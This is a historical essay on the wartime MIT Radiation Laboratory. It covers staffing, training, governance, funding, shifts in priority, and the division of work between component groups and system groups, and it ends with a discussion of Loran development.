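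Losing fifty of the younger men could have stopped whole projects, even though the laboratory was adding about sixty people a month at the time. Most of the people it could hire by then had no experience of microwaves, and younger staff members had been taking over work from their overloaded seniors since 1943. The demand would also have worried the other men of draft age, who could not know whether the next list would include them.

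Compton told Patterson that the uncertainty itself was doing harm, even before any of the men had left. He was writing to persuade, and may have made the situation sound as bad as he could. The laboratory could offer these men interesting work and good colleagues, but it could not promise that they would be able to stay.

### Women in technical jobs

The laboratory did not have the same success in protecting its technicians, draftsmen and mechanics from the draft, so it recruited and trained women to replace them. By the end of the war, about as many women worked in technical jobs traditionally done by men as in secretarial and clerical jobs. The non-staff included 1,407 women, who made up 52 per cent of the total. If nearly all of them did one of these two kinds of work, about 700 were in technical jobs.

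Historians usually put women at 36 per cent of the whole workforce in 1945. That figure is 1,407 divided by 3,897, which counts all the women among the non-staff employees but leaves out the women on the scientific staff. The true share was therefore higher, though probably not by much. Even if one staff member in ten had been a woman, it would have been only 39 per cent.

According to MIT Black History's *Radiation Lab Group 36 trainees, 1945*, MIT recruited more Black and women research staff for the laboratory and its other wartime units between 1940 and 1945, as military enlistment reduced the supply of workers. It gives no figures for the increase. The photograph it describes shows a group of trainees, so the laboratory was still training people in the last year of the war. A companion portrait, MIT Black History's *radiation lab group 23 1945*, includes Lauretta Reid and Louise Gaskins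 among the airport maintenance workers at Bedford.

Training did much less to bring women into the staff. The laboratory could teach someone to draw circuits or assemble a receiver during the war, but it had no time to educate a physicist from the beginning, and American universities had produced few women physicists before 1940. The laboratory also recruited scientists largely through men who recommended other men they had worked with. It had opened its workshops to women because it was short of technicians, and it trained them for that work.

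### How newcomers learned the work

The first physicists at MIT learned about radar largely from Bowen. The National Defense Research Committee called him the laboratory's chief source of information in its early days, both on the equipment and on how the Royal Air Force would use it. He could talk to every physicist when there were thirty of them, but in 1942 more than a hundred people were arriving every month.

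Tape, who came that February, had a doctorate in nuclear physics and no particular knowledge of electronics. He told the IEEE History Center that his new colleagues assigned him to the group working on indicators and gave him a pile of reports on the laboratory's work and problems, but he did not mention a course.

Tape probably learned more from his first large assignment. Senior officers knew little about radar and were often sceptical of it, so the laboratory decided to give them a four-page description of each American radar set in use, in production or being designed. Tape was the technical member of a team that also had a photographer, an artist and someone to arrange visits. The team visited Bell Telephone Laboratories, RCA, Westinghouse, General Electric and other companies. At one shipyard, the artist sketched where the antenna would go on the ship.

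Tape spent several months on these volumes, which he thought were probably the most secret collection of papers on radar at the time. He had just learned what radar was when the laboratory gave him the job, but it suited a beginner surprisingly well. He had to understand what each set was for but did not have to design anything, and the work introduced him to people all over the industry.

Once the equipment had reached the front, officers came back to describe how the sets had performed and what else was needed. They spoke at evening colloquia open to everyone in the laboratory. Tape remembered that these talks also helped morale. People could spend months on one part of a radar without seeing it work, and they found it stimulating to hear from someone whose life it had saved.

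New scientists also had more and more to read. By the end of the war, the laboratory and the other contractors working under Alfred Loomis had written about 2,000 technical reports. Newcomers could read these without taking up an experienced colleague's time, although reading could not replace working beside one.

Tape was a trained researcher, so we can learn little from his experience about how the laboratory taught a new technician or machinist. But it does show how someone without the right background could become useful quickly. By the autumn of 1944, while still working for the laboratory, he had moved from indicators to leading a small project on relaying radar pictures by radio, then to equipment for training operators, and finally to England.

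### Who left

The laboratory employed 6,215 people in all. If 3,897 of them were still there in August 1945, at most 2,318 had left by then. The number who had left would be smaller if anyone joined after August, because the total would include them too.

That can be turned into an annual rate by converting the headcounts in the table to person-years, each equal to one person employed for twelve months. If the staff grew steadily between the dates in the table, the laboratory had used between 8,600 and 8,900 person-years by August 1945. So no more than about 27 people left each year for every hundred employed.

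The laboratory would have had to hire about 2,600 people to grow by 1,197 between the end of 1943 and August 1945, if the average turnover rate held throughout. That rate covers everyone from division heads to typists, and it was probably higher among the non-staff, because the draft was taking men from the workshops and drafting rooms.

The Radiation Laboratory's most serious loss of senior scientists was to the atomic bomb project. Los Alamos opened in 1943 and needed experimental physicists who could run a large group under pressure, the kind of people the laboratory had spent two years recruiting. Bacher left that year to head a division at Los Alamos. Ramsey and Kenneth Bainbridge also went in 1943. Bainbridge had been one of the laboratory's first recruits, and he later directed the first atomic bomb test. Alvarez left MIT the same year, going first to Chicago and then to Los Alamos.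 Rabi was also invited, but he stayed at MIT and only advised the bomb project.

The Radiation Laboratory survived these losses partly because other people were ready to take over. Tape thought that Lee Haworth was already running the indicator group by the time of the relay project, because Bacher had moved up to a broader job. The group therefore had an experienced leader when Bacher left MIT. Finding one would have been much harder in 1941, because almost everyone had arrived within the past year.

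When the war ended, most of the staff went back to universities, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. DuBridge and Rabi wanted the scientists to write up what they had learned before they left, and OSRD set aside $500,000 to keep a publications office open for the first half of 1946. Louis Ridenour, who edited the resulting books, wrote in Henney that those who stayed often had to postpone or give up fellowships, professorships and jobs in industry. The office closed before the books were finished, and the authors completed them in their spare time without pay.

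## Who made decisions: the director, his deputies and the Steering Committee

By the end of 1942 the Radiation Laboratory had nearly fifty radar systems in development, up from about twenty in the middle of the year. Most of the workforce was new that year, and the teams developing these systems competed for experienced people, workshops and test aircraft, so someone had to decide which systems came first.

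The director and the Steering Committee ranked the laboratory's projects but delegated the choice of methods to the groups. If they put a radar for hunting submarines ahead of a gunsight, the submarine radar got people, parts and test flights first, but the receiver group still chose its own circuit. Only the director and the committee could see all the claims on the workshops, while the groups had the best idea of which circuit would work. The risk of this arrangement is that groups may build parts that do not fit together.

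### Who answered to whom

The table shows how authority was divided once the laboratory had reorganized in March 1942.

| Who | What they decided |
|---|---|
| Microwave Committee (NDRC Division 14 from late 1942) | The general programme and the budget |
| Alfred Loomis, its chairman | More specific instructions to the director |
| MIT | Contracts, accounts, buildings and security |
| Lee DuBridge, director | The overall direction of the laboratory |
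| F. Wheeler Loomis, associate director | Hiring, pay and daily administration |
| Isidor Rabi, associate director | The research programme |
| Steering Committee | The order of priority among projects |
| Division heads and group leaders | Methods, and the work of their own people |

DuBridge was therefore responsible to the Microwave Committee for the scientific programme, and to the president of MIT for the contract and for whatever happened on campus. Some of the same people, including Compton and Alfred Loomis, had roles on both sides, which reduced the risk of constant disputes. By July 1945 DuBridge and Rabi were themselves two of the sixteen members of the committee that supervised them.

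In Henney, DuBridge compared the committee to a board of trustees and praised its members for combining control with the confidence to leave him alone. They had supervised him more closely at first. In December 1940 Alfred Loomis and Bowles of the Microwave Committee sat on the four-member executive committee that supervised the laboratory, along with DuBridge and his business manager, Melville Eastham, who was president of the General Radio Company. MIT's electrical engineering department also had general oversight of the contract, although Compton wrote that everyone intended to make the laboratory as independent as possible, as soon as possible.

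By the beginning of February 1941 the set on the roof had detected plenty of buildings but no aircraft, and some observers doubted that it ever would. According to the National Defense Research Committee, DuBridge was in a gloomy meeting of the Microwave Committee in Washington on 7 February when news came by telephone that the staff had detected an aeroplane. The members then voted their confidence in the night-fighter programme. If the staff had needed another month, the committee might have cut the programme or ended it.

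### The director and his deputies

DuBridge later described his contribution as "largely administrative" and said he had not understood the more complicated circuits. He was modest, as his remarks about his training also suggest, but he left the circuits to others and had good reason to delegate. He also went to Washington almost every week to deal with the armed forces and the NDRC, so somebody else had to run the laboratory from day to day.

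Wheeler Loomis was DuBridge's deputy. One member of the laboratory said of the two men, "DuBridge said 'Yes.' Loomis said 'No.'" This division of labour was useful because DuBridge wanted physicists to bring him ideas, and they might have stopped if he had also refused them money or staff. Loomis handled everything from salaries to travel and moving expenses. The National Defense Research Committee thought that nothing else had done as much for the staff's enthusiasm as his handling of these matters, though DuBridge helped write that assessment of his own deputy.

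The pay rules caused resentment among the staff, but because they tied no salary to any particular post, Loomis and DuBridge could give a man a larger group, or take one away, without revisiting his pay. The laboratory was also temporary, so nobody had a long-term career there to protect.

Rabi headed the research division, and people throughout the laboratory brought him their technical problems. He also had to defend work that would not produce results for years. DuBridge admitted in Henney that it was "always a struggle" to give long-range research the attention it deserved while the armed forces were pressing for equipment. One such effort was the move to a wavelength of 1 centimetre. A night fighter's 0.75-metre dish would produce a beam of about 1 degree instead of 9, according to the beam formula, but nearly every part of the radar had to be developed again.

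Much of the 1-centimetre work went to a smaller laboratory at Columbia University, where Rabi also led the research. DuBridge explained that this group was deliberately kept away from MIT's equipment problems. The precaution was sensible, but the need for it suggests a weakness in ranking projects by urgency. A committee meeting weekly in wartime will nearly always have something more urgent to do than basic research, and apparently even Rabi's seat on it did not protect that research enough. Equipment for 1 centimetre was only just reaching production when the war ended.

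### The weekly meeting

The Steering Committee met weekly. Its members were the director, the associate directors, and the heads and associate heads of the divisions. It grew to about twenty people, only a few of them from MIT. By 1945 it also included representatives of MIT's administration, the NDRC and the Research Construction Company, the model shop next door. The members reviewed the main tasks, consulted Army and Navy officers about their needs, and set priorities.

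The National Defense Research Committee compared these meetings to a cabinet's because the people who made the decisions also carried them out. The laboratory had no separate planning staff whose conclusions the division heads could ignore. But the division heads had their own projects to defend, and they had reason to avoid attacking the projects of colleagues they would face again the following week.

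In 1942 the Steering Committee's members seem to have found it easier to add projects than to drop them. If the workforce grew by the same number each month that year, the laboratory had about 54 employees per system under development in mid-1942 and 34 at the end of the year. Some of the new systems were variants of older ones and needed less work, so the fall does not prove that the committee had spread people too thinly.

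Below the committee, each division head, group leader or project engineer had full responsibility for his task and full authority to carry it out. According to the National Defense Research Committee, all but a small minority coped with this freedom. The laboratory aimed for "effectiveness" rather than "efficiency", so its leaders accepted some waste if it saved time. That made sense in 1942, when ships could be lost because a radar arrived six months late, but it would be a poor rule for an organization with a fixed budget.

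### Money without long negotiations

The NDRC approved the contract with MIT on 25 October 1940, but the parties did not sign it until 5 February 1941. By then the laboratory had been at work for almost three months and had been running a radar for one month. MIT could begin before the contract was signed because its administrators trusted the NDRC to pay. MIT's president, Karl Compton, was also a member of the NDRC, so he was in a good position to judge whether it would.

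The laboratory's contract was a cost-reimbursement contract, under which the government paid what the research actually cost, including a share of MIT's general expenses. A fixed-price contract would have required the two sides to describe the product in advance and negotiate again if they changed their minds. Nobody in October 1940 could have described the laboratory's eventual products. Because the government was paying for the work instead of a specified product, DuBridge could move physicists from one kind of radar to another without asking anyone to redraft the contract.

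Purchasing was quick partly because MIT took risks. Government rules often called for competitive bids, which took time. Compton wrote in Henney that MIT would not let financial safety or convenience delay anything that had to be done to win the war. As a result, MIT made some purchases that the government later refused to pay for.

In the spring of 1941, MIT and John D. Rockefeller Jr. guaranteed salaries, which also let the laboratory go ahead with decisions before the money arrived. Compton considered the guarantees a risk but mentioned no loss, so Rockefeller probably never had to pay.

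The laboratory's funding later grew far beyond what MIT could have underwritten. In 1944–45 the NDRC allotted more than $4 million a month to Division 14, and over the whole war about 80 per cent of the division's contract money went to the laboratory. If that share held in 1944–45, the laboratory received about seven times its first year's budget every month.

### Starting work before anyone asked for it

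DuBridge wrote in Henney that the laboratory's staff studied the course of the war and tried to work out what the armed forces would need, usually without waiting for official requests. Many officers did not know what microwaves could do, so they could hardly have asked for equipment that used them.

The best example is the SCR-584, the anti-aircraft radar that came out of Project II. On 31 May 1941 the group working on it showed that a dish on the roof could follow an aircraft automatically. In June DuBridge approved buying a truck to carry a mobile version, called the XT-1. Officers from the Coast Artillery Board, which was responsible for anti-aircraft guns, had visited in May and shown strong interest, but no service had ordered the truck, and the group wanted it for experiments rather than as the model for a weapon.

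In February 1942 the Board tested the XT-1 and found that it could measure an aircraft's direction to within about 0.06 degrees, or some 10 metres at 10 kilometres, and its range to within about 20 yards. The officers judged it the best equipment they had yet tested for supplying a target's position to the computer that aimed the guns. In April the Signal Corps ordered 628 sets from General Electric, and later ordered more.

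DuBridge had risked the price of a truck and a few months of one group's time. A formal request would have required the Army to specify something nobody had built, or to wait until somebody built it. The group had the idea, DuBridge paid for it, and the Army decided it was a weapon, which complicates the idea that the centre chose the projects and the groups chose only the methods.

### From night fighters to submarines, 1941–42

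The laboratory's largest early change of direction took almost a year. In February 1941 its main customers still wanted radar for night fighters. The US Army asked for fifteen sets for trial models of the new P-61 aircraft, and the British later asked for ten for their Beaufighters.

That spring the test flights showed that the same radar could detect surfaced submarines. Echoes from the waves, which the staff had feared would hide small targets, were much weaker than expected. The group that ran the experimental radar on the roof soon began adapting the night-fighter set to search for ships and submarines. Over the summer they installed a version in a Navy aircraft, and on 26 September it detected a ship 40 miles away.

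The need was growing too. German night raids on Britain had eased by the summer of 1941, but submarines operating from French ports were sinking merchant ships faster than the Allies could replace them. Britain's older airborne radar used longer waves. Echoes from the sea hid many submarines from it, and their crews could detect its signals and dive before the aircraft arrived.

In July Denis Robinson came from the Telecommunications Research Establishment (TRE), Britain's main radar laboratory, with instructions to turn the Americans' attention to submarines. DuBridge began to wind down the night-fighter work and give the anti-submarine projects higher priority. By autumn the laboratory had at least five of them, each for a different type of aircraft.

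At first he kept the night-fighter programme going. The laboratory went on buying parts for the twenty-five sets, but the P-61 was badly delayed and the British were losing interest. Soon after Pearl Harbor, staff from the laboratory met Army Air Forces officers at Wright Field in Ohio. One officer proposed putting anti-submarine radar in some B-18 bombers for patrols over the Pacific. The others agreed that the night-fighter programme could not be saved because it lacked aircraft, and that the parts meant for the Beaufighters could be used for the anti-submarine radar with slight changes.

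By then German submarines were reaching the American East Coast. In January and February 1942, Army aircraft without radar flew 8,000 hours on patrol and attacked only four submarines. DuBridge gave anti-submarine radar the highest priority. Ten worn B-18s began to arrive at the East Boston airport in February, and the night-fighter specialists fitted them with radar. The first were back at Langley Field in Virginia by late March. The National Defense Research Committee credited one of them with detecting a submarine at 11 miles and sinking it on 1 April, during the aircraft's first night patrol.

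About ten months passed between the first detection of a submarine and the decision to give submarines priority. Converting the aircraft then took only a few weeks, largely because the roof group had been working on the problem since the previous spring, the parts were already on order, and Bell Telephone Laboratories had taken over the production version of the night-fighter radar.

DuBridge deserves credit for changing the order of priority, but the British helped greatly by telling him what they needed, and the delays to the P-61 made the old priority much easier to give up. The National Defense Research Committee called the end of the night-fighter programme "disappointing and inconclusive" and said that the success of the B-18s had restored the laboratory's confidence. The night-fighter work was not wasted, because Bell's improved set, the SCR-720, eventually went into service in large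 numbers.

### The decision to expand, December 1941 to March 1942

Until Pearl Harbor, DuBridge half expected the laboratory to close during 1942, but afterwards he sold his house in Rochester. Within a week of the attack he and a few colleagues were discussing how much the laboratory should grow, and the group leaders debated the question for the next three months.

The laboratory's staff had started out as researchers, but the armed forces now also needed them to turn experimental sets into equipment that factories could make, build small numbers by hand in the meantime, install them, train crews and find out how the sets performed in battle. DuBridge estimated that all this would take 3,000 people, about six times as many as he had.

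He could not hire them on his own authority because the Microwave Committee controlled the budget. Some of its industry members opposed the plan, arguing that the laboratory was taking on work that belonged to industry and was not set up to do engineering.

The industrial members' firms stood to gain from that engineering work, but their argument was reasonable. The laboratory had few engineers, and its staff had lost much of the previous spring to broken wires and loose connections. The industrial members could also cite Bell Telephone Laboratories, whose engineers were already turning the night-fighter radar into a product. If other firms could do the same, the physicists could stay with research and would not need thousands of new colleagues.

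Alfred Loomis argued that the laboratory had to follow its designs through until they were in use. The history of the night-fighter set also supported his argument. Two of the laboratory's men had gone to Bell with the model in May 1941 and stayed for the rest of the year to help with the engineering. Bell had more experience of this kind of work than almost any other company, so if it needed help from the people who had built the prototype, a smaller firm would need more. The large radio companies were also filling up with war orders, so the armed forces would have to turn to manufacturers that had never made radar.

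The committee sided with Loomis and recommended "a severalfold increase" in the number of scientists and engineers. Five of its first eight members were men from industry, so he probably had to win over some of them. He succeeded partly because of his standing with Bush and Compton, and partly because few people wanted to argue for a smaller war effort in the months after Pearl Harbor.

DuBridge reorganized the laboratory into divisions in March 1942 to make room for the newcomers. The workforce probably passed 3,000 in about May 1944, so his estimate held for roughly two years but was too low for the end of the war. Nobody tried the industrial members' alternative, so it remains unclear whether they were wrong.

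### How far the laboratory governed itself

Guerlac (1947), in *History of radar in World War II*, described the laboratory as close to "a scientist's dream of a scientific republic", limited only by the supply of scientists, and wrote of its "militantly defended autonomy". He knew the laboratory well as its historian from 1943 to 1946, but he saw it as an insider and in its later years, when it had already won most of its arguments with outsiders.

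The staff had unusual freedom. They could choose their own methods and often their own projects, and they asked officers to bring them military problems instead of specifications. An officer who asked for a set of a certain size and weight had already made some design decisions. If he explained how his crews searched for ships and where they failed, the physicists could propose a different kind of radar, and sometimes different tactics. The two sides might discuss a proposal for weeks, but once they agreed, the officers left most of the technical design to the laboratory.

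The laboratory could not make the armed forces buy anything. DuBridge wrote in Henney that it often took strenuous "selling" to convince them that they needed a new radar or that it would work. The services also controlled the aircraft, ships and guns that a radar had to work with. In the autumn of 1941 the Navy tested an experimental laboratory radar for aiming ships' guns, liked it, and ordered a production version called the Mark 9. The gun director it was meant to work with was then cancelled, and no ship ever received a Mark 9.

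Having to persuade others to adopt its ideas slowed the laboratory, but it was also a useful check on the physicists, who could be too optimistic about their own inventions. Their first radar gunsight for aircraft, for example, never got beyond a demonstration in January 1942, because they did not yet have a light enough transmitter. If the laboratory had been able to order its own designs into production, it might have wasted factory capacity as well as its own time.

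The laboratory's leaders gained influence by joining the committees that made the larger decisions. DuBridge, Compton and Alfred Loomis were civilian members of a radar committee under the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, and Rabi was the committee's chief analyst. To decide what research the country needed, the members imagined an invasion of North Africa followed by an advance through Italy. At each stage they asked whether radar would help, whether a suitable set existed and, if not, how urgent it was to develop one. Compton dated this exercise to early 1943, but the Allies had landed in North Africa the previous November, so it probably took place in early 1942.

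Calling the laboratory a "republic" overstates how democratic it was internally, because nobody elected the Steering Committee. Its members belonged to it mainly because they ran divisions, and at the end of the war only about one in sixty of the scientists and engineers had a seat. The National Defense Research Committee's comparison with a cabinet fits better, since the members had real power over their own departments but were appointed.

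DuBridge (1946) called the laboratory a "quasi-governmental agency" in *History and Activities of the Radiation Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology*. The government funded the laboratory and could also order it to stop work. In 1945, before the war with Japan had ended, OSRD instructed it to begin closing down its long-term research.

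## Component groups, system groups and the divisions of 1942

The Steering Committee could decide which radars took priority, but someone also had to make one group's transmitter work with another group's receiver. The way the laboratory grouped its staff affected how hard this was.

Organization by component, or "horizontal" organization, puts all the receiver specialists in one group and all the antenna specialists in another, and each group supplies its component for every radar. Under "vertical" organization, or organization by system, each radar or family of radars has its own team, which designs its own receivers and antennas. System teams take responsibility for complete radars, which no component group does, but they duplicate each other's work and may invent the same receiver several times.

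At the end of 1942 the laboratory had nearly fifty systems in development, each with five main components. If a separate team had designed all the components for each system, the teams would have had about 250 parts to design. Five component groups could have offered standard designs and adapted them where necessary, but they would still have had to handle up to 250 requests from the people building the systems. The laboratory took sixteen months to arrive at a mixture, in which component groups developed the parts and system groups combined them.

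### Seven technical sections and one to coordinate them

In November 1940 the first recruits divided the work among seven technical sections: pulsers, transmitter tubes, antennas, receivers, microwave theory, cathode-ray tubes and klystrons. An eighth, the coordination section, had to make the equipment fit together, including parts about to arrive from industry. The National Defense Research Committee described these sections in a report, but wrote elsewhere in it that the laboratory began with five groups. The accounts nearly agree, because five of the seven technical sections match the five components of the night-fighter set, and the other two covered theory and klystrons.

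Thirty physicists worked in eight sections, about four to a section. Rabi recalled that they "chose up just like a baseball team". They also worked freely across sections, to help colleagues in difficulty or sometimes to try solving someone else's problem themselves.

Even so, the staff soon found that they needed people responsible for the whole radar. On 16 December they agreed on a schedule and immediately set up a group to assemble the first set. In early February they set up another to run the radar on the roof, where anyone with a new component could try it in a working system. The laboratory had system groups within three months of opening, although it was still formally organized by component.

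Making parts work together on a roof was clearly much quicker than fitting them into an aircraft. The staff had the roof radar working two days early. They had promised a working set in the B-18 by 1 February but did not fly it until 10 March, more than five weeks late. They had also promised one in an A-20, a faster aircraft, by 1 March but did not fly it until late September, partly because the set was ready in June and the aircraft was not.

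Industry supplied components for the early sets, including a rebuilt Westinghouse pulser, Bell's copy of the British magnetron, and a dish from Sperry. The synchronizer was the only component the laboratory designed and built entirely by itself. It triggered the pulser, blanked the receiver while the pulse went out, and started the trace on the screen at the right moment. If the trace starts a microsecond late, every target appears 150 metres too close. The staff built about twenty synchronizers by hand in the first few months. Late in 1941 they changed the list of components by moving the synchronizer's functions into the same box as the indicator's circuits.

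### What the component groups could and could not do alone

A component group could improve every radar in the laboratory at once. In the autumn of 1941 the magnetron group learned from the British about "strapping", which connects alternate segments of the magnetron's metal block and makes the tube much more stable and efficient. The pulser group began with a Westinghouse unit that was too large and used too much electricity for an aircraft. The group developed better circuits and then adapted them for several different radars. In a vertical organization, each radar team would have had to learn these things for itself or hear about them from another team.

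A trial in England in June 1941 shows how separable the components could be. The laboratory sent over a night-fighter set in a Canadian aircraft, and British and American scientists compared it with the British equivalent. The two performed about equally well, but for different reasons: the American transmitter was more powerful, and the British receiver was more sensitive. For radars that are otherwise alike, the range varies as

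R ∝ (P / S)^¼

where P is the power of the transmitter and S is the weakest echo the receiver can detect. Suppose that the American set had four times the power but also needed an echo four times as strong. The ratio P/S, and so the range, would be the same for both sets. A radar with the American transmitter and the British receiver would have a ratio four times as high, which gives 41 per cent more range. The real figures may have been quite different, but the scientists did combine the best parts of each set and got a radar better than either.

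Components were not fully independent, though. The laboratory's first receivers detected the echo with a crystal, but the staff changed to a vacuum tube and later back to a crystal. By then crystals had become more sensitive than tubes, but a crystal was useful only if the transmit-receive switch could protect it from the outgoing pulse. The receiver designers therefore could not settle on a detector until the switch designers had solved that problem.

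Changing the wavelength affected nearly every part of a radar set. In the spring of 1941 the laboratory had magnetrons for 3 centimetres, which would give a narrower beam from the same dish. But the cable that carried the power at 10 centimetres would have had to be impossibly thin at 3. The staff replaced it with hollow metal pipes called waveguides, which required new joints, tuners, crystals and switches. They also needed a second switch to keep the transmitter from absorbing the echo. At 10 centimetres they had avoided that problem by choosing the right length of line between the magnetron and the main switch, but the early 3-centimetre magnetrons did not allow this.

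Even with one group for each component, the laboratory could end up with more than one design. During 1941 the indicator group worked on the plan-position indicator, a round screen that shows the surroundings like a map, with the radar at the centre. The laboratory built one version for a destroyer, the USS *Semmes*, and at nearly the same time a different version for an aircraft that searched for ships. By the middle of 1942 it still had two types. They may have suited their users better than a single standard, but the group had to develop and maintain both.

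### The argument over divisions

By early 1942 the laboratory was preparing to grow severalfold and could no longer rely on people moving informally between sections. Bowen, the British radar specialist, proposed dividing it into separate ground, ship and airborne units. Each would have had its own kind of customer and its own practical problems, such as keeping an aircraft set light or making a ship's set work on a rolling deck.

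The researchers who worked on components made a counterproposal that favoured their own groups. They had a good case, because one radar design could be adapted to several uses. In 1941 the laboratory had modified equipment designed for an aircraft, installed it on the *Semmes*, and put a similar set in a truck to watch over Boston Harbor. Separate units for aircraft, ship and ground radar might each have started from scratch. Bowen also had a good case, because the laboratory had begun developing radar for aircraft guns. This involved many combinations of aeroplane and gun, and a receiver specialist could not be expected to keep track of them all.

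In March 1942, DuBridge adopted a compromise that kept the component groups and added system divisions alongside them. The National Defense Research Committee dated the divisions to 1941, but in *Gerald F. Tape* (1991), Tape recalled that they did not yet have their names when he joined the indicator group in February 1942.

According to AirVectors, a history website, DuBridge created ten divisions. They fell into four kinds.

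| Kind of work | Divisions |
|---|---|
| Administration | Business affairs; buildings and maintenance; personnel |
| Research | Advance research, under Rabi |
| Components | Transmitter components; receiver components |
| Systems | Airborne; ground and ship; fire control (the aiming of guns); special systems |

The two component divisions became the largest in the laboratory. DuBridge wrote in Henney that separating them from the system divisions let their staff concentrate on components and allowed some standardization, which saved effort and made production easier. Bowen got specialists in particular uses of radar, although one division covered both ships and ground stations.

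The National Defense Research Committee explained that the number of divisions depended as much on how many people were able to lead one as on how the work naturally divided. If the laboratory had an "obvious principle of organization", it was to create a new section, group or division only when there was an obvious leader for it. When a leader left without an obvious successor, DuBridge and his colleagues often reorganized the group to suit the people who remained.

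Special systems is probably the best example. Its name does not refer to a particular use of radar. Its head, Luis Alvarez, conceived three of the laboratory's boldest ideas of 1942: a powerful early-warning radar, a precise bombing radar called Eagle, and a radar for guiding pilots down to a runway they could not see. The three had little in common except that Alvarez had conceived them. He left in 1943, and the committee's later description of the laboratory lists a division for beacons, which are devices that answer a radar's pulse with their own signal, but none for special systems.

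That description gives eleven divisions, later twelve. One of them was for Loran, the navigation system. Tape remembered that field service became a division once the laboratory began sending many people abroad. If beacons replaced special systems as a division, these two additions account for the whole increase from ten to twelve.

Building an organization around its leaders avoids appointing weak ones just to fill positions, but important work can go without a group if nobody prominent wants to lead it. The committee thought the policy suited research, which depends so much on individual insight, but nobody recorded which groups the laboratory should have created and did not.

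### How a radar took shape between the groups

The system groups were supposed to know the military problem. They talked to officers, read reports from American and British forces, and kept up with what the component groups could do. When they saw a need for a new radar, they wrote one description with officers of what it should do and another with technical colleagues of how it should perform. They then asked the component groups to develop the parts and deliver experimental models.

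The system group appointed a project engineer for each radar. He coordinated the design of the components, assembled them, and arranged laboratory and field tests. He also followed the radar through production design and into use, then worked on improvements. The component groups remained responsible for their parts, including how a factory would make them. Each radar therefore had one person in charge, but most of the people working on it belonged to other groups and were working on other radars too.

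A project engineer had formal authority but often had to rely on persuasion, since he could not order the antenna group to work on his dish first. The anti-aircraft project had already met this problem in February 1941, when it built its first roof system from whatever components it could borrow from the higher-priority night-fighter project. The Steering Committee could settle the most important of these conflicts, but it met only once a week.

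The component groups also passed ideas to the system groups. A more powerful tube or a better circuit often made a new kind of radar possible or prompted a large improvement in an old one. A receiver specialist who had solved a problem in an aircraft set could use the solution in a ship's set the following month, without waiting for a report. The National Defense Research Committee considered this exchange one of the main reasons for the laboratory's success. DuBridge went further in Henney and called friendly cooperation the laboratory's most essential feature. Both were describing an organization they had helped to run, and there was no similar laboratory with a different structure to compare it with.

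The laboratory and its fellow contractors wrote about 2,000 reports, or more than thirty a month. No one designing radar could have read them all closely, so they were probably more useful for looking things up than for keeping up to date. The evening colloquia brought people from different groups together. Tape thought ideas could move rapidly within the laboratory because "all you had to do was go to lunch with them". The staff also met for drinks on Friday evenings at the Commander Hotel, which they called "Project Four", continuing the numbering of the laboratory's first three projects.

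Secrecy could easily have prevented much of this. Military security usually limits people to the information they need for their own task, but a receiver designer at the laboratory could go to a talk about bombing and discuss it with an antenna designer the next day. This openness mattered more as the laboratory grew, because each person could know a smaller share of the staff.

### Pairs of people, and two theories about them

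A group of n people contains

n(n − 1) / 2

different pairs. The thirty physicists of December 1940 formed 435 pairs, so everyone could talk to everyone else fairly often. The 3,897 employees of August 1945 formed about 7.6 million, more than 17,000 times as many.

Divisions help because most of those pairs of people never have to talk. Twelve divisions form only 66 pairs, few enough for the division heads to handle at a weekly meeting. If the divisions had been equal in size, each would have had about 325 people, and only one pair of people in twelve would have been in the same division. But a division head cannot settle every voltage and dimension for 325 people. Much of the necessary contact was between project engineers and component groups, and the number of those links was probably closer to the 250 in the earlier example than to 66 or 7.6 million.

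Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, used the same formula in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He argued that new people slow a project down because experienced colleagues have to stop work to train them and everyone has more people to coordinate with. He concluded that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", which is now known as Brooks's law, though he admitted that he was oversimplifying outrageously. He made an exception for work that can be divided into tasks needing no communication, such as picking cotton, where twice as many workers finish in about half the time.

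The laboratory fits part of this argument. Its senior scientists were badly overloaded in 1943, the year after its workforce nearly quadrupled. But Brooks was writing about adding people to a single late project, and in 1942 the laboratory was starting dozens of new ones. The leaders of a new project can divide the work from the start, without having to redistribute half-finished tasks as they would on a late one. The laboratory's growth is therefore not a counterexample to Brooks's law. A proper test would require knowing what happened when DuBridge assigned more people to a radar that was behind schedule, and the general histories of the laboratory do not follow individual projects closely enough to show this.

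In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon described a way to limit the need for coordination. He called a system "nearly decomposable" if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than the interactions between them. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently in the short run. In the long run, the parts affect one another only through their overall behaviour, so the details inside each one hardly matter to the rest.

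Simon's example was heat in a building where thick walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the temperature is uneven at first, the cubicles within each room soon reach the same temperature, but the whole building takes much longer to even out. A room's average temperature is enough to predict how it will affect the next room.

A 10-centimetre radar was nearly decomposable in this sense. As long as the wavelength, the timing of the pulses and a few connections stayed the same, the receiver group could rearrange its circuits without consulting the antenna group. When the laboratory moved to 3 centimetres, almost all the groups had to change their designs together. Once the new parts existed, they could work separately again.

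The people fitted Simon's description less well than the equipment did. In that description, parts are nested like cubicles inside rooms, so each belongs to a single larger unit. A receiver designer belonged to a component division but might spend most of the week on a bombing radar that belonged to a system division, so his closest working ties could be with people outside his own division. Moving him into the bombing team would have put him in the same division as those people but separated him from the other receiver designers. The laboratory needed strong links in both directions, and its project engineers and group leaders spent time maintaining them.

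### Loran: a group that needed little from the others

The laboratory developed Loran with a largely self-contained group of 73 people. Loran was its only major project outside microwaves, so the component divisions could contribute little beyond their experience with pulses, timing and cathode-ray tubes. The project had been somewhat separate from the start. In 1940 the Microwave Committee set up a special committee under Ralph Bown of Bell Telephone Laboratories to supervise the industrial contracts for Loran and help organize the work.

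The difficult connections in Loran were between its own transmitters, timing equipment and receivers. The navigator relied on the difference between the arrival times of two stations' pulses, so an error of one microsecond moved the calculated position by 150 metres along the line between the stations. The target accuracy of a quarter of a mile, about 400 metres, therefore allowed an error of less than three microseconds. It made sense to keep the people who worked on these parts in one group, because a change to any part could affect the others.

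The armed forces were using Loran widely over the Atlantic in 1943, and by 1945 its stations also covered the Pacific, much of Europe, and the region between India and China. The Army and Navy had bought $71 million worth of Loran equipment by the end of July 1945, and the laboratory had helped develop all but one item. That is nearly 5 per cent of the $1.5 billion worth of equipment that DuBridge credited to the laboratory's work, though the Loran group made up less than 2 per cent of the peak workforce.

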